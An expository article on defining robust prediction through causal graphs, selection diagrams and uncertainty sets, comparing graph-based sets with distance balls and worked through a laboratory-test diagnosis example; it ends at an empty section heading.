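# Causal graphs and uncertainty sets: defining robustness from a known causal structure, and the difficulty of relying on one

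## Prediction under changed conditions, and what a causal graph says

A prediction model uses recorded features, X, such as a patient's age and test results, to predict an outcome, Y, such as whether the patient has a disease. Developers fit the model to data from one place and period and then use it in another. A new hospital may have older patients, or doctors who order fewer tests, and a model that did well on the old data can do badly there. Statisticians call such a change in the joint probability distribution of the features and the outcome a distribution shift. Robust prediction is the attempt to keep a model's errors tolerable under these shifts. One approach uses a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, to work out which shifts to prepare for.

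### Risk, and the worst case over a set

A loss function scores a single prediction, for instance 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one. The average loss over a distribution P is the model's expected loss, or risk, under P. Ordinary training searches for the model with the lowest average loss on the training data. This is sensible if future cases come from the same distribution as that data, but otherwise the model's loss on them may be high.

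To get more, a developer has to name the other distributions. The uncertainty set, U, is the set of distributions under which the model is supposed to perform well, and the highest risk that a model f reaches anywhere in U is its worst-case risk. Robust training looks for the model that makes this figure as low as possible:

min_f sup_{Q ∈ U} E_Q[ loss(Y, f(X)) ]

Here E_Q is the average when the data come from Q, and sup (supremum) is the maximum, or the value the risks approach if no distribution reaches it. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, call the choice of the set central to the framework. If U contains only the training distribution, the formula reduces to ordinary training. Adding a distribution to U, even one that will never occur, can raise a model's worst-case risk but never lower it. The developer gets no guarantee for distributions outside U.

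In practice, each environment, such as a hospital, country or period, has its own distribution. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) gives the example of a model fitted to data from ten countries that must also work in all other countries.

### A laboratory test

*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives a small example that shows how much depends on U. Y is 1 if the patient has a disease and 0 if not, O is 1 if a doctor orders a laboratory test, and L is the recorded result. The disease affects whether the doctor orders the test, and both the disease and the order affect the recorded result.

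In the training distribution, half the patients are sick, and doctors order the test for 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy. Test results follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0.5 for sick patients and −0.5 for healthy ones. The record holds a dummy value, L = 0, for each untested patient.

A model trained on these data to predict Y from O and L predicts "healthy" for every untested patient, because 73% of them are healthy. Among tested patients, 73% are sick, and the two bell curves overlap so heavily that the model predicts "healthy" only when the result is below about −1. The model is right for 75% of patients. Most of this accuracy comes from the doctors' habits, because a rule that predicted disease exactly when a doctor had ordered the test would be right for 73%.

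Thams and colleagues report that the model's accuracy is 16% in a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. The model gets every sick patient wrong and is right only about those healthy patients whose results fall below the threshold. They acknowledge that no hospital works like this. But if U contains such a hospital, the model's worst-case error rate is 84%, and robust training will give up accuracy elsewhere to reduce that rate.

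### Distance balls

The standard construction in distributionally robust optimisation, the field that studies the formula above, avoids describing shifts at all. It admits every distribution within a chosen statistical distance of the training distribution P:

U = { Q : D(Q, P) ≤ ρ }

D may be a divergence, which compares the probabilities of the same events under two distributions, or a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Much of the appeal is that only the radius ρ is then left to choose.

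*Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2026) points out that a distance ball bounds the size of a shift without modelling how the shift arises. This is a weakness because a ball large enough to cover the shifts that matter may also include shifts that the data-generating process cannot produce, while a smaller ball may leave out some that matter.

Two changes to the laboratory example illustrate this when D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common choice. In the first, a hospital short of laboratory capacity tests only 33% of its sick patients and 6% of its healthy ones. In the second, doctors order tests exactly as before, but the results are reversed, so that sick patients get the results that healthy patients used to get and vice versa. Both new distributions lie at a divergence of about 0.25 from the training distribution, and the model's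 accuracy is about 63% under either. No radius includes one change and excludes the other, even though the cutback is an ordinary event and the reversal would require the disease to start working differently.

The problem gets worse as the real shift gets larger. Shen and colleagues observe that shifts often run in a particular direction, so a ball wide enough to reach a distant environment also includes everything equally far away in every other direction, which is especially harmful when there are many variables. *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* (2024) illustrates this with a toy problem where the average of one variable moves by s. The ball needs a radius of √2·s to reach the new distribution, and the resulting decision becomes more cautious as s grows, while a method that uses the known structure of the shift becomes less cautious. By contrast, according to *Distributionally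 Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016), divergence balls are often not rich enough to contain the relevant distributions.

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, searched for the 60% of patients on whom a real diagnostic model did worst. They wanted to know how a change in the way doctors order tests would affect the model. When they let the distribution of all the features vary, the worst group had a markedly different age profile from the original patients, so the result described a new population instead. When they let only P(test order | patient information) vary, the age profile stayed the same.

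### Graphs and mechanisms

The causal graph for the laboratory example has three arrows: Y → O, Y → L and O → L. The variables with arrows into V are its parents, or direct causes. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting point, hence the usual name, directed acyclic graph or DAG. Each variable has a mechanism, the process that generates it from its parents, written P(V | parents of V), and the joint distribution is the product of the mechanisms:

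P(Y, O, L) = P(Y) · P(O | Y) · P(L | Y, O)

Probability theory equally allows the factorisation P(O) · P(Y | O) · P(L | Y, O), which gives the same numbers, so the algebra alone does not make the first factorisation causal. The difference appears when something changes. Suppose the hospital starts to test everyone. In the causal factorisation, only P(O | Y) changes. In the other, P(O) changes and so does P(Y | O), because the share of tested patients who are sick falls from 73% to 50%.

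The causal approach assumes that one mechanism can change while the others stay the same. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (Bing, Wahl and colleagues, 2023) notes that this assumption has several names, including autonomy, modularity and independence of cause and mechanism. *Provable Guarantees on the Robustness of Decision Rules to Causal Interventions* (2021) illustrates it with an insurer that offers lower premiums to people who have taken a driving class. More risk-seeking drivers will then take the class, which changes the link between risk aversion and the class, but there is no particular reason to expect a change in how accidents happen. But the assumption can be false. A laboratory swamped with extra orders might make more mistakes, and then a change in P(O | Y) would also change P(L | Y, O).

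A structural causal model adds detail to the graph. As Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, define it, it consists of background variables from outside the model, a probability distribution over them, and a function for each recorded variable that sets its value from its parents and the background. One such model for the laboratory example is:

Y = N_Y

O = 1 if N_O < σ(2Y − 1), otherwise 0

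L = O · (Y − 0.5 + N_L)

N_Y is a fair coin flip, N_O is uniform between 0 and 1, and N_L is a standard normal variable. The logistic function σ gives the testing rates, with σ(1) about 0.73 and σ(−1) about 0.27. The graph alone doesn't specify the functions, so it is compatible with many joint distributions, whereas a full structural causal model determines exactly one.

### Interventions and hidden common causes

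Pearl and Bareinboim take each function to be invariant unless someone intervenes on it. The intervention do(O = 1) replaces the function for O with the constant 1 and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. This differs from observing that O = 1. Among patients whom doctors chose to test, 73% are sick, but P(Y = 1 | do(O = 1)) is 50%, because ordering a test doesn't affect whether a patient is sick. Many shifts are milder. For example, the hospital that cut its testing to 33% and 6% changed the mechanism for O without making O a constant.

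The example so far assumes that the background variables are independent. Suppose instead that frail patients get more tests and have higher results, and that nobody records frailty. Frailty is then a hidden common cause of O and L, which diagrams usually show as a double-headed arrow between them. P(L | Y, O) now depends partly on which patients doctors choose to test, so a new ordering policy will change it even if the laboratory and the disease stay the same. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore treat a shift in a conditional distribution as a real change in the process only when the conditioning variables are enough to adjust for such confounding.

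### Reading independences off a graph

A graph also has implications that data can contradict, and d-separation is the rule for finding them. Take two variables, a set S of variables whose values are known, and a path between the two that may run along arrows in either direction. S blocks the path if either of these holds:

- the path contains a variable in S that has an arrow leaving it along the path;
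- the path contains a collision node, where two arrows meet head to head, and neither that node nor any of its descendants is in S.

If S blocks every path, the two variables are independent given S in every distribution compatible with the graph.

In the chain age → treatment → recovery, knowing the treatment blocks the only path, so age gives no further information about recovery. Knowing the value of a collision node, where two arrows meet, has the opposite effect and can make independent variables dependent. In Pearl and Bareinboim's example, two coins are independent until someone reports that at least one shows tails. After that, heads on one coin means tails on the other.

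In the laboratory example an arrow joins every pair of variables, so d-separation yields no independences. If we add a variable H for the hospital, with a single arrow into O, then O is a collision node on the path H → O ← Y. H and Y are therefore independent, and the share of sick patients is the same in every hospital. Knowing O opens the path, so the share of sick patients among those tested can differ between hospitals. The model above relied on that share. Inferring a graph from independences in data is harder. All the graphs in a Markov equivalence class imply the same independences, and the inference also requires faithfulness, the assumption that no independence in the data comes from effects that happen to cancel.

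### Where the approach came from

The worst-case formula comes from operations research. *Distributionally Robust Newsvendor with Moment Constraints* (2020) traces it to Herbert Scarf's work on how much stock to order when demand is uncertain. Early uncertainty sets contained every distribution with given moments, such as a mean and variance. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) notes that these sets always include some implausible distributions that ample data could rule out. Sets based on statistical distance, which have an adjustable radius, came later.

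The causal approach dates back at least to 1943, when, according to Bühlmann, the economist Trygve Haavelmo observed that a prediction from an outcome's direct causes stays valid when other parts of the system change. Pearl and Bareinboim formalized the question of what carries over between populations as the problem of transportability. They also introduced selection diagrams, which mark on the causal graph where two populations may differ. In one of their examples, someone wants to apply the results of a Los Angeles treatment trial in New York. The records contain language proficiency but not age, and proficiency differs between the cities. If the only difference is that New Yorkers acquire their language skills younger, the Los Angeles result applies without adjustment. If New Yorkers are older, it may not, because age can alter the response to treatment. The recorded data can look the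 same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing which mechanism differs.

Meinshausen (2018), in *Causality from a Distributional Robustness Point of View*, joined the two lines of work. As Bing and colleagues state the result, if the outcome is a linear function of its causes plus noise, and U contains interventions of any strength on every variable except the outcome, then that causal function is the unique solution of the worst-case formula under squared loss. They extend it to nonlinear functions with a short argument. Write Y = g(X) + ε, where g is the causal function and the noise ε has mean zero. If an intervention sets X to a value a, the expected squared error of a model f is

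(g(a) − f(a))² + Var(ε)

When f = g, this error equals Var(ε) for every a. Any other f differs from g at some a, and its error is larger under the intervention that sets X to that value.

In the laboratory test example, nothing in the record causes the disease, so by the same reasoning the only predictor robust to arbitrary interventions on O and L is a constant, the 50% base rate, which ignores the test result. Thams and colleagues call such predictors overly conservative when shifts are not arbitrarily strong, and Shen and colleagues make the same criticism of causal prediction models on moderately shifted data.

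## Turning a known graph into an uncertainty set

A developer often knows enough to ask for less than robustness to arbitrary interventions on both the test order and the result. Hospitals may differ in how doctors order tests, for instance, while the disease and the laboratory work the same way everywhere. Four steps turn this kind of knowledge into an uncertainty set:

1. Draw the causal graph.
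2. Mark the mutable mechanisms, meaning those that may differ between environments.
3. Collect every distribution that keeps the unmarked mechanisms as they are in the training data and replaces the marked ones with anything at all.
4. Decide how far each marked mechanism may move, and discard the distributions that go further.

Once the marks are in place, the graph determines the set in step 3, but steps 2 and 4 require knowledge of how hospitals differ.

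### Marking the mutable mechanisms

The standard notation for step 2 is Pearl and Bareinboim's selection diagram, in which extra nodes point at the mutable mechanisms. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) defines it for two structural causal models with the same graph. A selection node S points at a variable if the models differ in that variable's function or in the distribution of its background variable. In the laboratory example, a single arrow S → O marks the ordering policy P(O | Y) as mutable.

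Leaving out a selection node assumes that the mechanism is the same in both populations. *Transportable Causal Effect Estimation across Networks under Interference* (2026) uses a more cautious definition, in which a selection node marks any mechanism that may differ. This suits prediction better, because the developer hasn't seen the future environment. An unnecessary selection node makes the uncertainty set too large and the model too cautious, but a missing one leaves the developer with no guarantee when that mechanism changes.

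*Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2019) uses selection diagrams for prediction. In its example, a model diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain and aspirin relieves it, and neither effect should vary between hospitals. Smoking, which is not in the records, raises the risk of both lung cancer and heart disease, and doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers because of the heart risk. How often they do so depends on local practice, so the selection node S points at aspirin. Aspirin is therefore a collider on the path cancer ← smoking → aspirin ← S. By the rules of d-separation, using aspirin as a feature opens this path, so the model's predictions come to depend on local prescribing. The developer can see this from the graph without any data from a second hospital.

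### The set itself

Let V₁, …, V_d be the variables and let M list the mutable ones. The graph-based uncertainty set is

U = { Q : Q(v₁, …, v_d) = ∏_{i ∈ M} Q_i(v_i | pa_i) · ∏_{i ∉ M} P(v_i | pa_i) }

Here pa_i stands for the values of V_i's parents, P is the training distribution, and each Q_i can be any conditional distribution. In the laboratory example only O is mutable, so every member of the set has the form

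Q(Y, O, L) = P(Y) · Q(O | Y) · P(L | Y, O)

Two numbers specify each member of the set: the share of sick patients whom doctors test and the share of healthy patients whom they test. The set is therefore a square, with the training distribution at (0.73, 0.27).

If the graph includes unrecorded variables, the product includes their mechanisms, and summing over their values gives the distribution of the recorded data. In the aspirin example, this distribution is the sum over K of P(K) · P(T | K) · Q(A | K) · P(C | T, A), where K is smoking, T is cancer, A is aspirin and C is chest pain. A developer can write this set down but can't compute it, because the records contain nothing about K.

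Each factor must be the distribution of one variable given its direct causes in the graph. Thams and colleagues illustrate why by adding the patient's age, A, to the laboratory example as a cause of testing. Someone could factorise the joint distribution as P(Y) · P(O | Y) · P(L, A | O, Y) and let only P(O | Y) change. The algebra is valid, but P(L, A | O, Y) stays fixed, so testing more people changes the age distribution of the hospital's patients, which no real change in testing policy does.

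The formula also lets each mutable mechanism vary independently of the others. If both the age distribution and the ordering policy are mutable, U contains every combination of the two, even if hospitals with older patients always test more.

Two familiar kinds of shift are special cases. In covariate shift, the features cause the outcome, X → Y, and the selection node points at X:

U = { Q(X) · P(Y | X) }

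The mix of cases changes, but cases with the same features have the same chance of each outcome. In label shift the arrow runs the other way, Y → X, and the selection node points at Y:

U = { Q(Y) · P(X | Y) }

Label shift occurs, for example, when a disease becomes more common without any change in its symptoms. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms*, present it as one case of a mechanism shift, an arbitrary change in P(V | parents of V) for some variable V. In the laboratory example, a new ordering policy changes both the distribution of the features and the chance of disease given the features, so it is not covariate shift. It is not label shift either, because the prevalence of the disease stays at 50%.

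Marking some mechanisms as changeable leaves a model nothing to learn. Suppose X → Y and the mechanism of Y may change freely. For any model that gives a definite yes or no, the uncertainty set then includes a distribution in which Y is always the opposite of the model's prediction, so its worst-case error is 1.

The set can also contain cases that are absent from the training data. If the training hospital had no patients over 80, the graph may still imply that the disease works the same way in a patient of 90, but the data don't show how it works at that age. To avoid this problem, the set in *Robust Optimization in Causal Models and G-Causal Normalizing Flows* (Visentin and Cheridito, 2025) fixes the mechanism of the target variables and lets everything else change, but restricts the target's parents to values that the training distribution covers. Visentin and Cheridito point out that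 an earlier theorem on the robustness of causal predictors needs the same condition but doesn't state it.

### Marking one arrow

A selection node frees the whole mechanism of a variable, which may be more than the developer wants. Suppose the number of tests that a patient gets follows the equation

tests = a + b · age + c · severity + noise

If the mechanism is mutable, a new hospital can order tests in any way, including at random or without regard to age. But the developer may believe that hospitals differ only in how they respond to severe illness. For such cases, Subbaswamy and colleagues mark individual arrows as unstable. They define an edge-strength shift as a change in the natural direct effect along one arrow. The natural direct effect is the average change in a variable when one of its parents changes and the other parents keep the values they would have had without that change.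 In the equation above, raising severity by one unit has an effect of c, so marking the arrow from severity to tests as unstable lets c vary and keeps b fixed.

Marking every arrow into a variable amounts to marking its mechanism, so the arrow notation covers both cases. A variable without parents gets an extra node to supply an arrow. The arrow notation can also separate a direct effect from a hidden common cause. If Y affects X and the two also share an unrecorded cause, the developer can mark Y → X as unstable and keep the double-headed arrow stable. This choice requires more detailed knowledge, though. As the same paper notes, a shift in a variable's mean and a change in the strength of an effect can also look identical on the graph.

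### The laboratory test worked through

Take the simple rule that a patient is sick if and only if a doctor ordered the test. Let a be the testing rate among sick patients and b the rate among healthy ones. Half the patients are sick, so the rule's error is

½(1 − a) + ½b

In training, a is 0.73, b is 0.27, and the error is 0.27. If the ordering policy may change freely, the worst case is a = 0 and b = 1, where doctors test all the healthy patients and none of the sick, and the rule is wrong about every patient.

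The developer can exclude such hospitals by limiting how far the log-odds of testing may move. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which here gives 1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones. A move of 1 multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.7. If each log-odds can move separately by at most 1, the worst hospital tests the sick less and the healthy more until both rates reach 50%. The order then carries no information about the disease, and the error is 0.50. If both log-odds must move by the same amount in the same direction, the worst cases are a hospital that tests 88% of the sick and 50% of the healthy, and one that tests 50% of the sick and 12% of the healthy, each with an error of 0.31.

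| What may change | Worst testing rates (sick, healthy) | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73%, 27% | 0.27 |
| Prevalence only, freely | 73%, 27% | 0.27 |
| Both log-odds together, by at most 1 | 88%, 50% or 50%, 12% | 0.31 |
| Both log-odds together, without limit | approaching 100%, 100% or 0%, 0% | 0.50 |
| Each log-odds separately, by at most 1 | 50%, 50% | 0.50 |
| The ordering policy, freely | 0%, 100% | 1 |

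The graph, the rule and the training data are the same in every row. The rule is wrong for 27% of both sick and healthy patients, so a change in prevalence doesn't affect its overall error rate, but a change in how tests are ordered can make it much less accurate. A developer who marked only prevalence as changeable would get a reassuring figure that is correct for that uncertainty set but of no use in a hospital with a different testing policy.

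The constant predictor is the natural comparison because its error is 0.50 under every ordering policy. If sick and healthy patients' log-odds can each move independently by more than 1, the constant has the better worst case. If the two always move together, the rule never does worse than the constant, however large the move. Whether hospitals differ in whom they test therefore matters more than how much they differ in overall testing.

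A limit of 1 is also easy to exceed. The hospital short of laboratory capacity, which tests 33% of the sick and 6% of the healthy, corresponds to a joint fall of about 1.7 in the log-odds. The rule's error there is 0.37, above the supposed worst case of 0.31.

### Comparison with a distance ball

The Kullback–Leibler divergence from training to the hospital that tests half of each group is 0.12 nats. A distance ball with this radius gives the rule "sick if and only if tested" a worst-case error of about 0.50, the same as the separate limits on the log-odds. But the ball also contains, for example, a population in which the prevalence of the disease rises from 50% to 73% and nothing else changes, since its divergence is 0.11 nats. The graph-based set excludes this population because the graph has no selection node on Y.

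The difference affects how other rules are evaluated. A rule that always predicts "healthy" has an error equal to the prevalence, which can reach 74% inside the ball. Its worst-case error is therefore 0.74 over the ball, compared with 0.50 over the graph-based set. A developer who expects only the ordering policy to vary, but uses the ball, would penalise this rule for prevalences above 50%, which changes in that policy can't produce.

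The ball also omits the extreme in which doctors test only healthy patients, which lies 1.31 nats away. A developer who wanted to include it would need a radius so large that the ball would also contain a population in which everyone is sick, at 0.69 nats. The reason is that the divergence adds up contributions from all the mechanisms. For two distributions that follow the same graph,

D(Q ‖ P) = Σ_i E_Q[ D( Q(V_i | pa_i) ‖ P(V_i | pa_i) ) ]

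A radius limits only the total change, so it can't allow a large change in the ordering policy without allowing an equally large change in the disease.

### Parametric limits on a mechanism

Thams and colleagues generalise the limits on the log-odds. They add a shift function s, with a parameter δ, to the quantity that governs a mutable mechanism. For the test order this is

P_δ(O = 1 | Y) = σ(η(Y) + s(Y; δ))

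where η(Y) is the original log-odds and σ turns log-odds back into a probability. The function must equal zero when δ = 0, so that the training distribution belongs to the set. Choosing s = δ moves all patients together, and s = δ₀(1 − Y) + δ₁Y moves healthy and sick patients separately. The developer then limits δ to a bounded region. If several mechanisms are mutable, each one has its own shift function.

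The method requires each mutable mechanism to belong to a conditional exponential family. Mechanisms for variables with finitely many values always meet this requirement. Normal distributions do too, and for them δ can measure a shift in the mean in standard deviations. The original log-odds η(Y) can have any form, but the change to them has to follow a formula.

The shape of the region matters as well as its size. In the laboratory example, limiting δ₀ and δ₁ to 1 each gives a worst-case error of 0.50. Requiring δ₀² + δ₁² ≤ 1 instead gives 0.43, because the two rates can no longer both move by the full amount. With more variables, the choice of region becomes harder to interpret. In an experiment on images of faces, Thams and colleagues let the probability of each attribute, such as baldness, change separately for every combination of its parents' values. This took 31 parameters, and they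 limited the length of the parameter vector to 2. Few domain experts could say whether 2 is realistic without looking at the resulting probabilities. They could more easily judge whether the share of older women who are bald might rise from 4.7% to 10.9%, as it did under one shift in this set.

Thams and colleagues warn that the worst-case loss may be too optimistic if the chosen shifts miss important real-world changes. In the table, a developer who assumes that all testing rates move together gets a worst-case loss of 0.31, but a hospital that changes whom it tests can exceed that figure without any unusually large change.

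### Intersecting the graph-based set with a ball

A developer who doesn't want to choose a formula can put a distance ball around the mutable mechanism alone. Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts*, define such sets as an intersection. A distribution belongs if it differs from training only in the mutable variables Z and if their new distribution is close to the old one:

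U = { Q : Q = ν(Z) · P(other variables | Z), D(ν ‖ P(Z)) ≤ ρ }

In their hospital example, age affects both the choice of drug and the outcome. The age distribution of diabetics may differ between a large city hospital and a small rural one, so the selection node points at age. The ball limits how far the age distribution can shift, and the graph keeps the effect of the drug fixed.

The divergence is the logarithm of the largest ratio between new and old probabilities. If the radius ρ is ln 2, no age group can become more than twice as common as in training. The set then consists of every population that can be formed by selecting at least half the training patients according to age.

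The formula assumes that all common causes are recorded and that the mutable variables have no parents. The test order fails the second condition because it depends on the disease. Singh and colleagues note that in such cases the ball can be placed around the conditional distribution, but they leave experiments to future work. In the laboratory example, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence and a radius of 0.12 nats, the rule "sick if and only if tested" keeps its worst-case error of 0.50, and the worst-case error of "always healthy" falls from 0.74 to 0.50. The intersection excludes the change in prevalence but still allows the change in test ordering that matters.

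A ball around one mechanism can still include unrealistic changes to it. Thams and colleagues examine a related method, which takes the worst subgroup of a chosen size among the sick and among the healthy. If the subgroup is smaller than 27%, it can consist entirely of untested sick patients and tested healthy ones, so the worst case is again the hospital that tests only healthy people. A shift function that ties together the testing rates of the sick and the healthy excludes that hospital.

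### Transport balls that respect the causal structure

The graph can also be used in defining a Wasserstein distance. A transport plan describes how to move probability from the training distribution to a new one, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that any plan moves it. Ordinary plans ignore causal structure. Visentin and Cheridito give an example in which X is ε or −ε with equal probability and Y is the sign of X. As ε shrinks, this distribution approaches one in which X is always 0 and Y is a coin flip. The Wasserstein distance between the two goes to zero, even though X predicts Y perfectly in the first and not at all in the second.

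*Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) compares four versions of the ball. The ordinary ball allows any transport plan. Adapted transport requires plans to respect the order of the variables, and G-causal transport requires them to respect the graph. The paper's own version, structural causal optimal transport, also preserves the structural equations, so only the distributions of the noise variables can change. For the same radius, each ball lies inside the one before it.

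They illustrate the last two with a model of age, A, and education, E, in which both noise variables are standard normal:

A = U_A

E = αA + U_E

A ball that respects only the graph includes distributions with a different relationship between age and education. The structural ball keeps α fixed and lets the two noise distributions vary. For the loss (A − E)², the worst case over the graph-respecting ball was 5.5% higher than over the structural ball at a radius of 0.1, and 30% higher at a radius of 0.4. For (A + E)², the gap stayed below 2%, so how much knowing the equations helps depends heavily on the loss.

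Structural equations also help with sampling error. If the developer wants an ordinary Wasserstein ball around the observed data to contain the distribution that produced them, the required radius shrinks at a rate of about N^(−1/d) with N observations of d variables. With ten variables, ten times as much data reduces the radius by only about 21%. Ehyaei and colleagues obtain a rate that doesn't depend on the number of variables, and under their most favourable cost function the same increase in data reduces the radius by about 68%. These radii account only for sampling error, not for how much another hospital's distribution might differ from the one that produced the data.

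Knowing the equations means knowing much more than the graph. In the structural causal model for the laboratory example, doctors order a test if N_O falls below a threshold, and the threshold is higher for sick patients. Sick patients therefore get at least as many tests as healthy ones under any distribution of N_O, so the extreme hospital is impossible. But another model, with separate noise variables for sick and healthy patients, has the same graph and permits that hospital. Both models fit the training data equally well, so we can't tell from the data which is right. Ehyaei and colleagues avoid some of this ambiguity by assuming that noise is additive and that there are no hidden common causes, but the test order, which is either 0 or 1, doesn't fit the additive form.

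None of these balls holds any mechanism fixed. Even the structural ball allows disease prevalence to change, since N_Y is one of the noise variables. A developer who expects only the ordering policy to vary would have to add that restriction separately.

Visentin and Cheridito write "G-causal" to avoid confusion, because "causal" in the name "causal Wasserstein distance" usually refers to the flow of information from past to present. Zhang and Wang (2026) use "causal" in this information sense in *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure*. One of their applications is a seller who sees features such as the weather and must decide how much stock to order before demand is known. A transport plan is causal if, given the old features, the new features do not depend on the old demand. This definition involves no causal graph and would be the same if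 demand caused the weather. In the laboratory example, it would forbid plans that change the test order differently for sick and healthy patients, even though an ordering policy may change in that way.

### Choosing the marks and the limits

Data can help somewhat with the two choices that the graph leaves open. In *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms*, Avery, Pendse and Jensen (2025) study treatment decisions where the graph is known but the mechanisms are not. In one of their examples, experts agree that LDL cholesterol affects heart attacks and similar events but disagree on the size of the effect. To find mutable mechanisms, they pool data from two sources and test whether each variable still depends on the source given its parents. If it does, the variable's mechanism differs between the sources.

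Avery and colleagues set bounds on each coefficient by fitting the structural equations separately to subsets of the data, such as different cities, and taking the smallest and largest values. The range between the bounds can include zero, which lets the set cover some uncertainty about whether an arrow exists. Users of distance balls often set the radius in a similar way, from the divergences between the training data and its subsets.

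These methods describe the environments already in the data. A test may find no difference between two hospitals that share an ordering policy, but a third hospital may have a different one. Observed ranges can also be too narrow to cover a new environment. If eleven cities are drawn at random from the same population, the eleventh has a 2 in 11 chance of falling outside the range of the first ten on any given coefficient. With several coefficients, the chance that at least one falls outside is higher.

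Some researchers therefore skip step 4. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria let mutable mechanisms change without limit because failures in safety-critical settings can do serious harm and accurate bounds are hard to specify. Singh and colleagues, like Thams and colleagues, object that this makes models too conservative. The laboratory example supports both sides. Without a limit, the worst case is a hospital that nobody would run, but a limit of 1 on the log-odds excludes an ordinary shortage of laboratory capacity. A developer can compute the worst-case error for a range of limits and look for the one at which the model stops being useful. For the rule "sick if and only if tested", with separate limits, that limit is 1, which allows a hospital to test sick and healthy patients equally often. Doctors can more easily judge whether such hospitals exist than choose a radius in nats.

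## Computing a model's worst-case loss over the set

The rule "sick if and only if tested" makes only two kinds of mistake, so a one-line formula gives its error for any pair of testing rates. Few models are that simple. A developer evaluating a finished model before deployment typically has a sample of past cases, the model's loss on each, and a list of mutable mechanisms with limits on how far they may move. The developer must estimate the loss under a given shift without data from the shifted hospital, and search the uncertainty set for the shift with the highest loss.

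### Reweighting past cases

If a new distribution Q differs from the training distribution P only in its mutable mechanisms, the loss under Q is a weighted average of the losses under P:

E_Q[ loss ] = E_P[ w · loss ], with w = ∏_{i ∈ M} Q(v_i | pa_i) / P(v_i | pa_i)

The other mechanisms are the same in both distributions, so they cancel out of w. In the laboratory example, w is the new probability of a patient's test order divided by the old one. The developer doesn't need a model of the test results. Thams and colleagues point out that the developer doesn't need access to the prediction model either, only a list of its losses.

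For the hospital that tests 33% of its sick patients and 6% of its healthy ones, an untested sick patient from the training data gets a weight of about 2.5, and a tested healthy patient gets about 0.23. The rule gets only these two groups wrong, and each makes up 13.4% of the training patients. The rule's error in the new hospital is therefore 0.134 × 2.5 + 0.134 × 0.23, or about 0.37, which agrees with the direct calculation.

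The trouble starts when some weights are large, because the estimate then depends on a handful of cases. Thams and colleagues work this out for a feature X that follows a standard normal distribution in training and whose mean moves by δ. If the quantity of interest is simply the average of X, the variance of the reweighted estimate from n cases is

[ exp(δ²)(1 + 4δ²) − δ² ] / n

This variance is about 13/n for a shift of one standard deviation and about 300,000/n for a shift of three, compared with 1/n for a direct sample from the new distribution. Shifts in binary variables increase the variance less. In a simulated version of the laboratory example that included age, the reweighted estimate stayed close to the true loss when the ordering policy changed, but its variance rose sharply when the average age changed.

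Reweighting also can't supply cases missing from the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that records from an emergency department can't show how a model handles events that happen only in intensive care.

Even with good estimates, the search is difficult because the reweighted loss can have several peaks as δ varies. Finding the highest one is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case.

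### A quadratic approximation

Thams and colleagues get around both problems by approximating the loss near the training distribution with a quadratic function of the shift:

E_δ[ loss ] ≈ E[ loss ] + δᵀg + ½ δᵀHδ

The shift gradient g and the shift Hessian H are the slope and curvature of the loss at δ = 0. Both turn out to be averages over the training data, with no weights involved. For a binary variable W with parents Z, and a shift that adds the same δ to the log-odds of W for everyone,

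g = E[ cov(loss, W | Z) ]

H = E[ cov(loss, (W − E[W | Z])² | Z) ]

For other distributions in the exponential family, a suitable function of W replaces W. The formula for g means that if, among patients with the same Z, those with W = 1 have higher losses, then making W = 1 more common will raise the average loss. To estimate g, the developer fits one regression that predicts the loss from Z and another that predicts W from Z, multiplies the two residuals for each case, and averages the products.

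In the laboratory example, testing a sick patient makes the rule's prediction correct, while testing a healthy patient makes it wrong. When all testing rates move together, the two effects cancel and g is zero. The curvature H is 0.091, so the approximate error is 0.269 + 0.045δ². At δ = 1 this gives 0.314, close to the exact value of 0.310. At δ = 3 it gives 0.68, but the exact value is 0.45 and no joint shift can raise the error above 0.50.

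When the rates for sick and healthy patients may move separately, the developer has to search over two parameters. Maximising a quadratic function inside a ball, ‖δ‖ ≤ λ, is a standard problem in numerical optimisation, known as the trust-region problem. The function may curve upwards in some directions, which would normally make a search unreliable, but specialised algorithms find the global maximum in polynomial time. For λ = 1, the maximum of the quadratic approximation is 0.431, and the exact worst case is 0.427. The same algorithms handle any single quadratic constraint, so a developer can allow larger shifts in some directions than in others. They are not guaranteed to find the global maximum in polynomial time when each parameter has its own limit.

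The approximation's error is at most a constant times ‖δ‖², where the constant depends on how much the covariances change between the training distribution and the shifted one. The approximation is exact for linear models with squared loss when the shift moves the mean of a normal variable without parents. It is inaccurate when a model's errors on typical training cases are a poor guide to its errors on the cases that the shift makes common. But its variance stays manageable. For the standard normal feature above, the variance is (1 + 5δ² + 3.75δ⁴)/n, or about 350/n at three standard deviations instead of 300,000/n.

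### A test on synthetic faces

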